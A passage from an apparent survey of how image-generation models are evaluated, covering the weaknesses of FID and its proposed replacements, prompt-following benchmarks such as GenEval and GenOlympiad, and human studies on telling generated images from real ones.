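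Another fault is that FID's classifier was trained on ImageNet, which has no category for human faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2022) found that the parts of a portrait that influenced FID were often things ImageNet does have labels for, such as hats and ties. When they selected from a generator's existing pictures to match the mix of ImageNet labels in the real portraits, FID improved substantially, although the generator was the same and its pictures were no better. This makes FID especially doubtful for faces, the subject of the best-known picture strip. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) cites this work when discussing its own FID scores for close-up textures. Those scores were far worse than typical ImageNet ones, but the paper notes that scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable.

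Stein and colleagues (2023) ran what was then the largest experiment on how people judge the realism of generated images, and compared the judgments with 17 automatic measures. No existing measure closely matched human opinion. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that FID underrated diffusion models of faces compared with human perception. If so, the ImageNet and COCO curves may understate how much realism improved when diffusion replaced GANs.

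In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) adapted Heusel's damage tests to use distortions more complex than blur or noise. They scrambled some of the compressed codes from which a network rebuilds a picture. FID sometimes improved as the pictures got worse. It also did not reflect the steady improvement of pictures that a generator was refining step by step.

Guidance also complicates these scores, because developers often tune its strength for the best FID rather than the best-looking pictures. The conflict between FID and the Inception Score that Ho and Salimans found persists in newer models. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), raising the guidance of SiT, an ImageNet model, from 1.5 to 7 worsened FID from 3.8 to 22.4 but raised the Inception Score from 254 to 467.

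The benchmark also includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two general-purpose models that generate images from prompts. With 25 steps, their FIDs on ImageNet were between 20 and 29, while a specialised single-step model scored about 4. Yet the specialised model's images had visible distortions in faces and fine details, while the general-purpose models' images were coherent, so ranking the three by FID alone would get the order of visual quality wrong. The test puts the general-purpose models at a disadvantage because they were not trained to imitate ImageNet's snapshots.

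### The case for keeping FID

Researchers know about these faults and still use the score. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) calls FID the most widely reported measure in the same sentence that mentions its serious flaws. One reason is the cost of human evaluation. In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) regard human judgment as the gold standard, but note that it is expensive and impossible to reproduce exactly. A laboratory comparing hundreds of training runs cannot convene a panel for each one. FID also lets researchers compare new systems with older ones, because nearly every paper since 2017 has reported it.

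FID is more trustworthy for large differences than for small ones. The fall from about 28 for GLIDE's predecessor to 7 for Imagen, or from 27.6 to 3 on ImageNet, is too large for resizing or sample size to explain if the researchers followed the standard procedure, and it matches the visible improvement in the pictures. A gap of a few tenths between two current systems could come from any of the faults above. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) adopts a common compromise by reporting FID with the Inception Score, precision, recall and several newer measures.

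### Replacements, and a jump that moves

The proposed replacements change the network that extracts features from the pictures, the method for comparing the two sets, or both. Jayasumana and colleagues used CLIP's features and maximum mean discrepancy, which doesn't assume that the features are normally distributed. Stein and colleagues recommended features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled pictures.

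For each of six networks, Yang and colleagues divided the generated pictures' Fréchet distance by that of real photographs outside the training set, so those photographs score exactly 1. They then averaged the results so that a generator cannot score well by doing well on only one network. On this scale, SiT scores 8.44 and RAE-XL 3.26. The best model they trained directly on such distances scores 1.89 at 256 by 256 pixels. FID suggests that generators passed real photographs in 2024, but by this measure they were still well short in 2026. Yang and colleagues do not present the measure as a substitute for human judges, and it still relies on means and covariances, as FID does.

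Vashist and colleagues replaced the bell-shaped cloud and the balls with Chamfer distance, which has two parts. The first measures realism as the average distance from each generated picture to the nearest real one. The second measures variety as the average distance from each real picture to the nearest generated one. In the earlier example with real pictures at 0, 1, 2 and 3, adding the absurd picture at 9 raises the realism distance from 0.4 to 1.8 and leaves the variety distance at 1.1. The absurd picture therefore worsens the realism score and no longer improves the variety score.

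The largest gain in the ImageNet record comes at a different point under this measure. Vashist and colleagues rescored BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 on 100,000 images each, computing the Chamfer distances from DINOv2 features. Lower is better in every column.

| System | FID | Chamfer distance, realism | Chamfer distance, variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN) | 6.67 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.09 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
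| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 1.92 | 58.0 | 53.9 |

By FID, nearly all the progress came between the two GANs. By the realism distance, the GANs were fairly close and the big improvement came with diffusion. By the variety distance, the two steps were almost equal. Chamfer distance is new, and the evidence for it so far comes from the people who proposed it, but its realism results fit Stein and colleagues' finding that FID underrates diffusion models. The two leading systems of 2022 had almost the same FID, so a reader relying on that score would have missed what may have been the largest gain in realism in the series.

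## Tests of whether an image matches its prompt

The Inception Score and FID do not take the prompt into account. Shuffling the captions of 30,000 generated pictures, so that the caption for a red sofa was paired with a picture of a giraffe, would change neither score. This mattered less for ImageNet generators, because a classifier could check each picture for one of 1,000 known labels. But a written prompt can describe any objects in any number, colour and arrangement, and no classifier has a category for every combination.

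One early remedy was to run a captioning program on the generated picture and compare its caption with captions written by people. This method lowers the score of a good caption that uses different words. Newer tests compare the picture with the prompt directly. An invented prompt, "two red cubes to the left of a blue ball", illustrates how these tests work and what each would miss.

### One prompt under three kinds of automatic test

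CLIPScore is the simplest. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to mark captions written for photographs, and other researchers then used it to mark pictures drawn from captions. The score rescales the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the caption, *c*, and the picture, *v*:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0)

In practice the cosine runs from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying it by 2.5 gives scores from about 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues tested the score on 32,000 photographs, each paired with a true caption and a copy of that caption with one noun wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87 per cent of the time.

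A picture with no ball would therefore probably get a lower CLIPScore. But a picture of two blue cubes to the right of a red ball contains the same shapes and colours as the prompt. If the cosine were 0.32 for a correct picture and 0.31 for this one, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.78, and a change of lighting might affect the score more than the mistake does. The score also doesn't show what the mistake was.

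Object detection gives a more specific result. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 short prompts of six types: one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, one coloured object, two objects in a given position, and two objects of different colours. They checked the pictures with a network trained to find the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO. Those include sports balls but not cubes, so suppose that someone has trained the network on cubes as well. A program could then combine GenEval's checks:

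1. Draw a box around every cube and ball, and count them.
2. Cut out each object, replace its background with grey, and use CLIP to pick the likeliest colour.
3. Compare the centres of the boxes, and require both cubes to be left of the ball by a minimum distance.

The picture passes only if every check succeeds, and the program reports any that fail. Swapped colours would fail the second check. But if one cube partly hid the other, the detector might draw a single box around both, and a correct picture would fail. The test might also pass cubes with melted corners, because it measures prompt-following and not realism.

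The third approach uses a network that answers questions about pictures. In TIFA (2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, and the score is the share of questions that the network answers as expected when given the picture. The example might produce six questions, on the presence, number and colour of the cubes, the presence and colour of the ball, and the position. If only the position were wrong, the picture would score 5/6, or 0.83. If the language model did not produce a question about position, the same picture would score 1.

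VQAScore (2024) asks a single question and uses the probability that the network gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = *P*("Yes" | picture, "Does this image show two red cubes to the left of a blue ball?")

This covers the whole prompt, but the result is again a single number with no explanation, and it is unreliable if the network confuses left and right. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods in a score called Soft-TIFA. The network answers one question about each part of the prompt, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers. If it gives 0.95 to five right answers and 0.1 to the one about position, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the geometric mean is 0.65, so one clear mistake lowers the score more.

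All these tests are only as good as the networks that score the images. Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with people's judgments of 1,200 images. GenEval's results matched people's judgments 83 per cent of the time and CLIPScore's 80 per cent, while two people agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. The two metrics' overall figures are close partly because CLIPScore does well on easy prompts. On counting, GenEval's agreement with people was 22 percentage points higher than CLIPScore's.

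Asking questions about an image is not always better than measuring its similarity to the prompt. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) found that TIFA and several related methods did not significantly outperform CLIPScore and similar measures, particularly on a hard set of mistakes that generators had actually made. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of 2,400 pictures. The table gives some of their rank correlations, where 1 means the score ranks the pictures in the same order as people do and 0 means no relationship.

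| Type of prompt | CLIPScore | TIFA | VQAScore | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Left, right, above, below | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Depth, such as "behind" | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Number | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Complex | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No score was best for every type, and none worked well for depth. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods built on them, so these correlations may not hold for newer generators.

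### Comparisons by human raters

People can judge the whole prompt at once, but their answer depends on what researchers ask them. Google published DrawBench with Imagen in May 2022. It has about 200 prompts in 11 categories, including counting, unusual colours, positions, rare words and written text. Raters compared sets of images from two systems and chose which set matched the prompt better and which was of higher quality. If one system drew three red cubes beside the blue ball and another drew only the ball, raters would reasonably prefer the first, although both were wrong.

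Raters preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2, GLIDE, latent diffusion and an older system on both questions. The comparison was not neutral, because Google had written the prompts and run it, but it separated the systems, which ordinary captions no longer did well. When the Imagen team asked raters in 2022 whether COCO captions accurately described the pictures, Imagen's pictures scored 91.4 out of 100, nearly matching the original photographs at 91.9.

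The Parti team released a larger collection of more than 1,600 prompts, PartiPrompts. Raters preferred Parti's 20-billion-parameter version to its 3-billion-parameter version 63 per cent of the time for realism and 76 per cent of the time for the match with the prompt. This shows a gain from enlarging one design, but does not rank Parti against Imagen or DALL·E 2.

In 2023 a group led from Stanford University published HEIM, a broader evaluation of 26 generators on 12 qualities, including prompt-following, realism, originality, bias and speed. No generator was best on all 12. DALL·E 2 had the highest human rating for prompt-following, but it was only 47 per cent accurate on a set of prompts about objects, counts and positions.

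### What DALL·E 2 got wrong

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tested DALL·E 2 soon after OpenAI announced it (*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, 2022). They gave it 14 prompts designed to expose weaknesses and judged ten pictures for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one entirely correct picture, but none produced ten.

"A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2" called the system's visual quality stunning. DALL·E 2 usually drew all the objects when a prompt named only two or three, and it drew a maple tree without leaves when the prompt mentioned January in New England. It did much worse at relations between objects. When a prompt asked for a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster, no picture showed that arrangement. DALL·E 2 also failed to make an old man's parents look older than him, and when a prompt asked for a pear in seven pieces, only one picture had seven.

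Marcus and colleagues pointed out that the measure of success depends on the purpose. An illustrator can pick the best of ten pictures, while a safety-critical system has to be right every time. Ten pictures are too few to measure how often a generator fails. When Marcus and colleagues asked for an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain with no umbrellas, five of the ten pictures were right, but two were right when they tried again with nearly the same wording.

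Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a larger and more systematic test in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose 15 relations, eight physical, such as "in" and "under", and seven involving an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". They wrote five prompts for each relation, such as "a teacup under a cylinder", using random pairs from a list of six objects and six agents. They collected 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, or 1,350 in all. Each of 169 participants saw ten prompts with their pictures and selected every picture that matched.

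Participants accepted 22 per cent of the pictures on average, 17 per cent for physical relations and 28 per cent for those involving agents. "Touching" had the highest rate, at 42 per cent, but results varied widely between prompts. Participants accepted 87 per cent of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and 11 per cent for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL·E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from familiar scenes in the training data and not from understanding the relation.

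The contrast between prompts supports that explanation, although the researchers could not inspect OpenAI's training data. The low average is harder to interpret. Random pairs produce unusual scenes, and participants did not judge human drawings of the same prompts, so the study does not show how well an artist would score. "Helping" is also hard to recognise in any still picture. These problems matter less for "in" and "on", yet DALL·E 2 did badly on those too.

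### How GenEval wore out

GenEval let researchers track the same skills from one generator to the next. In the original results, the score rose from 0.23 for minDALL-E, a small open model inspired by the first DALL·E, to 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.50 for version 2.1 and 0.61 for IF-XL, a 2023 diffusion model. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent models score around 0.90. *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly checks and revises its pictures, reached 0.94.

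By then the score no longer reliably measured the remaining mistakes. Kamath and colleagues had three people judge each image from eight generators on all 553 prompts, and compared the results with GenEval's own scores. They also tested six of the generators on longer versions of the prompts, because developers now often have a language model add detail to a prompt before the generator receives it. All figures are percentages.

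| Generator | Year | GenEval | People | GenEval, longer prompts | People, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
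| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval underrated the Gemini model by nearly 18 points on the original prompts. Its object detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which dining tables usually have people or chairs around them. When Bagel generated a clear image of a dining table without either, the detector missed the table. Kamath and colleagues call the growing mismatch between GenEval and human judgment "benchmark drift". It can also change how models rank. GenEval scored Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, although people rated Gemini slightly higher.

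Some of the gap may predate the drift. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues reported that IF-XL scored 0.72 with human raters and 0.61 on GenEval. Later evidence also suggests that many of the remaining "mistakes" are GenEval's marking errors. *EPIC* (2026), which presents another method for improving prompt-following, used the language model GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. This check cannot give a corrected score, because it used another AI model instead of people and covered only rejected pictures.

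The human scores rose quickly but fairly evenly, with no capability jump. Stable Diffusion gained 14 points in the seven months from version 2.1 to XL and 19 in the eleven months from XL to version 3, roughly two points a month in each period. The longer prompts also account for much of the later improvement. They raised FLUX.1-dev's score by 22 points with no change to its parameters. A generator can therefore follow prompts better because a language model has rewritten the request more helpfully.

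T2I-CompBench, a 2023 collection of 6,000 prompts, shows that image generators improved at different rates on different skills. In results published with its later version, T2I-CompBench++, the score for putting colours on the right objects rose from about 0.38 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.81 for Stable Diffusion 3, while the score for two-dimensional positions rose from about 0.12 to 0.32. Different programs score the two skills, so the gap does not measure exactly how much harder positions are, but positions clearly had more left to improve.

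To replace GenEval, Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 prompts, each with three to ten parts. A part is an object, a property, a number or a relation, so "Two red cubes to the left of a blue ball" has six. People judged pictures for half of the prompts. The best generator, Qwen-Image with longer prompts, got 85.3 per cent of the parts right but only 35.8 per cent of whole prompts.

The second figure, though much lower, follows largely from the first. If each part independently had an 85.3 per cent chance of being right, a six-part prompt would succeed 39 per cent of the time (0.853⁶), and prompts of three to ten parts would succeed 38 per cent of the time on average. At 95 per cent per part, success on six-part prompts would rise to 74 per cent. A modest gain in accuracy per part can therefore look like a leap when a test counts only perfect pictures. Independent errors do not fully explain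 the results, however, since success on the longest prompts was close to zero, while this calculation predicts 20 per cent.

The drift continues even when a question-answering network replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues tried VQAScore with three such networks, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each network judged images from older generators well but got progressively worse on generators newer than itself. Soft-TIFA held up better, though Kamath and colleagues warn that it may drift too.

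### Which of the 2022 failures lasted

Simple versions of several failures have largely disappeared. With longer prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7 per cent of GenEval right. Even if all its mistakes were in one of the test's six types of task, it would still have got about 80 per cent of that type right. So by 2025 a leading generator could usually draw the requested number of objects, up to four, put two objects in the requested position and give each the right colour. In 2023 the best generators that Ghosh and colleagues tested got only 15 per cent of positions and 35 per cent of colour pairs right.

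Models have also become better at depicting relations, but unusual ones remained difficult for longer. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's test on DALL·E 3. They had to reword 25 of the 75 prompts because of OpenAI's content rules, so the comparison is inexact. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2 on every relation they compared. For "in", "on" and "near", people accepted more than 80 per cent of DALL·E 3's pictures, compared with less than 40 per cent of DALL·E 2's.

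Fu and colleagues then reversed the prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly, especially for "chasing", "in" and "on". Most prompts that combined two relations also did poorly. This fits the idea that DALL·E 3 relied on familiar scenes, but only loosely, because the correlation between success and a language model's estimate of how likely each sentence was came to just 0.09. They turned off the usual rewriting of prompts, so ordinary users may have had better results.

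On GenEval 2, newer generators still had trouble with relations. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99 per cent of the time but got their relative positions right only 60 per cent of the time. Generators had therefore overcome their 2022 failure with common, single relations, but their trouble with crowded or improbable arrangements lasted until at least 2025.

Negation has been harder to fix. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators, most of them from 2025, on pairs of prompts such as a desk with and without a lamp. It used three networks to estimate how strongly the lamp appeared in each picture, then subtracted the estimate for the "without" prompt from the estimate for the "with" prompt. A perfect score would be 1, and 0 would mean that "without" made no difference. The three generators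 with downloadable parameters scored below 0.04, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09.

Those scores make the problem look worse than it is, because the estimate averaged only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for the object. The unwanted thing clearly appeared in both pictures in 8 to 19 per cent of pairs, and the negation only partly removed it in another 9 to 25 per cent. Most of the other pairs were too faint for the networks to classify, so the study does not give an overall failure rate. People who checked 420 pairs also found that unwanted things often persisted. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of failures in prompt-following, also describes the opposite mistake, in which a generator removes more than the prompt excluded. The failure with negation that Marcus and colleagues saw with umbrellas had therefore persisted through several generations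 of models, though these tests did not include OpenAI's 2026 generators.

Image models have improved enough at counting, writing and reasoning that researchers have had to make the tests much harder. GenOlympiad has 801 prompts, including one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131 and another for a page with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". An AI model first answers easy questions about the picture, such as whether it shows many dice, and any failure means a score of zero. For most of the hard questions, the model then marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die, and a program does the counting and arithmetic. On 117 hard questions, this raised agreement with people from 68 to 92 per cent.

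The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the picture met every hard requirement. In the fifth row, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. In the last row, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote code to draw each picture.

| System | All prompts | Writing | Quantities | Space and 3D | Hidden calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
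| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | 33.0 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 |

The overall score roughly doubled from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2, a step Altman compared with five years of progress in language models. The score rose by less than one point in the nine months before GPT-Image-1.5, and almost all of the gain came in the four months after it. On this measure, GPT-Image-2 was a capability jump, though the earlier rate of progress is based on a single interval. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because Hu and colleagues excluded pictures in which the marking program could not locate the evidence,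 and the excluded pictures differed between systems.

Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so low scores here do not mean that generators usually fail at ordinary requests. They also cite results from two other demanding tests. GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6 per cent on GenExam, which covers school and university subjects, and Nano Banana Pro passed 53.7 per cent of the mathematical drawing tasks in MathGen.

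In 2022, DALL·E 2 filled its baseball picture with gibberish captions. Generators now render text better than they perform most of the other skills GenOlympiad tests, so the failure to produce readable text was temporary, though they still make mistakes in long passages with strict rules. Counting has improved more slowly. Generators usually get small groups right, but exact quantities in the dozens and precise measurements remain unreliable.

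Reasoning failures have at least two causes. One is missing knowledge or arithmetic, which a language model can often supply. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the details and rewrote the prompt, GPT-Image-2.5's success on hidden calculations rose from 6.5 to 55.8 per cent. The other is that the image generator still could not reliably draw exact geometry in late 2026. With the same rewriting, its strict score on space and 3D fell from 18.4 to 12.5 per cent. Drawing with code scored higher, at 26.7 per cent, but the resulting pictures were rated less visually appealing than GPT-Image-2.5's.

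## Experiments on whether people can tell generated images from real ones

The most direct test of realism is to mix generated pictures with real ones and ask people which are real. Researchers were doing this by 2015, and people's scores have not fallen steadily as generators improved. In 2022 people did slightly worse than chance with faces from a GAN, but a few years later another group got 85 per cent right with portraits from much newer systems.

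### Fooling rate, accuracy and bias

The fooling rate is the share of generated images that viewers judge to be real. It means little alone, because it depends on how readily viewers answer "real". Psychologists call a tendency to favour one answer "response bias". Suppose a test has 50 photographs and 50 generated images. A viewer who calls 90 per cent of each kind real has a fooling rate of 90 per cent, and a viewer who calls 10 per cent of each kind real has a fooling rate of 10 per cent. Both get half the answers right, and neither can tell the two kinds apart.

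To allow for it, one can compare the fooling rate with the share of real images that the same viewers accept as real. A common measure of the gap is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of real images judged real) − z(share of generated images judged real)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A viewer who accepts 84 per cent of the real images and 50 per cent of the generated ones as real has a d′ of about 1. A warier viewer who accepts 50 per cent of the real images and 16 per cent of the generated ones has about the same d′. A d′ of zero means the viewer can't tell the images apart, and a negative d′ means that generated images pass as real more often than real ones do.

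### Tiny pictures, 2015 and 2016

In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, Denton, Chintala and colleagues built a chain of GANs that started with 8 by 8 pixels and added detail in stages. They showed 15 volunteers a mix of the chain's pictures, pictures from an ordinary 2014-style GAN and real CIFAR-10 photographs, all about 32 pixels wide. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds before a grey mask replaced it.

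Over about 10,000 judgements, the volunteers accepted more than 90 per cent of the photographs as real. They accepted about 40 per cent of the pictures from the best version of the new system and at most 10 per cent of those from the ordinary GAN. The fooling rate had at least quadrupled in a year, though two data points aren't enough to tell whether progress had sped up.

In 2016 Salimans and colleagues hired online workers to tell real CIFAR-10 pictures from generated ones, and the workers were wrong about 21.3 per cent of them. This error rate covers both real and generated pictures, whereas the earlier fooling rate of 40 per cent covers only generated ones. With equal numbers of each, a 40 per cent fooling rate and a 90 per cent acceptance rate for real photographs give an overall error rate of 25 per cent, which is close to the 2016 result.

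Salimans and colleagues could themselves tell generated CIFAR-10 images from real ones with more than 95 per cent accuracy. They suspected that the workers did not know the dataset well or did not try hard enough. Results also changed drastically when workers found out which answers were wrong, because they learned to recognise the generator's flaws. With handwritten digits, however, workers were right only 52.4 per cent of the time, and the researchers' colleagues could not find any flaws either.

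*Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reused this test, with nine pictures shown at a time and feedback on mistakes. Workers were wrong 24.4 per cent of the time with the new system and 15.6 per cent with a version of DCGAN. Each figure is based on 9,000 votes. The procedure was the same for both generators, so this comparison is more reliable than one between figures from separate papers.

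### HYPE and the size of a face

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to turn such experiments into a standard test. They recruited 30 people for each generator through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Candidates first had to correctly identify at least 65 per cent of the real images and 65 per cent of the generated ones, which excluded the people who were easiest to fool. Those who qualified knew that half the images were generated and earned two cents for every correct answer.

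The timed version of HYPE measures how briefly an image can be shown before people can no longer tell real images from generated ones. The first image appears for half a second. Later images are shown more briefly after consistently correct answers and for longer after mistakes, within limits of 100 milliseconds and one second. In the untimed version, each person judges 100 images with no time limit, and the score is the percentage of wrong answers. A score of 50 per cent means that people are guessing. The untimed version cost about $60 per generator, compared with $360 for the timed one, and ranked the face generators in the same order.

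The table gives some of the untimed results. StyleGAN and BigGAN used the truncation trick, which gives up variety for realism.

| Generator and subject | Width in pixels | Generated images judged real | Real images judged real | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, celebrity faces | 64 | 62.2% | 60.7% | 50.7% |
| Progressive growing, celebrity faces | 64 | 46.2% | 65.6% | 40.3% |
| StyleGAN, faces from Flickr | 1024 | 28.4% | 73.2% | 27.6% |
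| BigGAN, Samoyed dogs | 128 | 23.5% | 83.8% | 19.9% |
| BigGAN, French horns | 128 | 9.0% | 94.5% | 7.3% |
| BigGAN, baseball players | 128 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9% |

In 2019, attentive viewers accepted StyleGAN's thumbnail faces about as often as real ones. When the faces were 1024 pixels wide, which left far more room for visible flaws, viewers caught more than 70 per cent of the generated ones. Their error rate on these large faces fell to 19.0 per cent when StyleGAN generated them without the truncation trick.

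The thumbnails did worse in the timed version. People settled at an average exposure of 439 milliseconds, supposedly long enough to classify StyleGAN's faces accurately, yet people with unlimited time did no better than chance. Practice may explain the discrepancy, since each person in the timed version saw 450 pictures and learned after every answer whether it was right.

### Faces that passed more often than real ones

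In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid published a test of whether people could tell real faces from those generated by StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they chose 400 generated faces of varied origin, gender and age, mostly with plain backgrounds, and matched each to a real face from StyleGAN2's training photographs. The 315 participants judged 128 faces each and got about 48 per cent right.

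That is slightly below chance, and with more than 40,000 judgements the difference is unlikely to be luck. Miller, Steward and colleagues found the reason in *AI Hyperrealism* (2023) by splitting the data by race. Participants judged 69.5 per cent of the generated White faces to be human, but only 52.2 per cent of the real ones. For other faces, the figures were 50.5 per cent for generated and 51.3 per cent for real. Accuracy was therefore about 41 per cent on White faces and 50 per cent on the rest. White faces made up a quarter of the set, which gives an average of 48 per cent, so they account for the entire shortfall.

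Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 White adults in the United States. Each judged 50 real and 50 generated faces, without a time limit. They judged 65.9 per cent of the generated faces to be human, against 51.1 per cent of the real ones, and their average d′ was −0.49. Four of the five faces that people most often took for human were generated. Miller and colleagues call this effect hyperrealism.

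They explain the result by StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69 per cent of which showed White people. A generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data, so its White faces should be especially average, and average faces tend to look familiar. In a second experiment, with 610 adults, viewers drew the wrong conclusions from cues such as proportions, familiarity and memorability. A machine-learning program using the same attributes could separate the faces with high accuracy, so the generated faces did differ from real ones.

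Participants who misjudged more of the generated faces were also more confident in their judgements of them, so a person's confidence is poor evidence that they can spot a fake.

Between the 2019 and 2022 tests, the fooling rate for large faces rose from 28 per cent to 70 per cent for White faces and about 50 per cent for others. The technology had improved, but the tests also differed. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used random output and people who had passed a qualifying test. The StyleGAN2 faces in the 2022 test had been checked for obvious faults, such as an extra face in the background. Miller and colleagues defend the check because people who use generated faces also discard the bad ones. The 2022 test is therefore a fair test of the faces people meet online, but it does not measure the generator's typical output.

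### Diffusion pictures and paintings, 2023 and 2024

Early text-to-image diffusion models may have been slightly worse than GANs at producing photorealistic faces, though they could also draw almost anything else. Farid offers the comparison of faces in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* as an intuition, without a formal study behind it. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), participants judged 66.9 per cent of real photographs and 44.2 per cent of generated images to be real. On an even mixture, that is about 61 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

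Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked his readers in October 2024 to classify 50 pictures as human-made or AI-generated. Roughly half were generated, and the styles ranged from Renaissance to digital art. About 11,000 readers took part. His post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60 per cent and a mean of 60.6.

A score of 60 per cent on 50 pictures is weak evidence that one particular person has any skill. Someone who guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5 pictures, which is 7 percentage points. A score of 60 per cent, or 30 right, is only 1.4 standard deviations above that average, and about one guesser in ten does at least as well. The average of 11,000 independent guessers has a standard deviation of 7/√11,000, or less than 0.07 points, so lucky guessing can't produce a mean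 of 60.6 per cent.

Even with 11,000 people, luck could have affected the average score, because everyone judged the same 50 pictures. If they had all followed one useless rule, such as calling every picture with a blue sky human, they would all have got the same score, which could easily have been 57 or 43 per cent. Shared rules did affect the answers: readers answered as if 75 per cent of the pictures in nineteenth-century styles were human work, but only 31 per cent of the digital art, although Alexander had warned them not to judge by style. The crowd had some skill on these pictures, but another 50 might have given a noticeably different average.

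Alexander had also left out generated pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and most of those in the glossy style people associate with DALL·E. The test therefore measured how well people judge subtle differences in style and quality, and was harder than spotting generated art in everyday life.

Microsoft researchers Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) tried to test people on a mix of images closer to what they see every day. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* analysed a week of play in August 2024 on an online game called Real or Not. The 12,500 players judged 15 images per game and made about 287,000 judgements in all. Most of the generated images came from diffusion models such as DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion 3, and they included both obvious fakes and difficult ones. Players were right 62 per cent of the time.

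Roca and colleagues describe the players' average score as only slightly better than flipping a coin. That comparison is a little misleading, because about two thirds of the images were generated, and a player who answered "AI" every time would have beaten the average with about 68 per cent right. The separate rates for real and generated images are more informative. Players judged about 59 per cent of the real images and 37 per cent of the generated ones to be real, so they could tell them apart, but not well.

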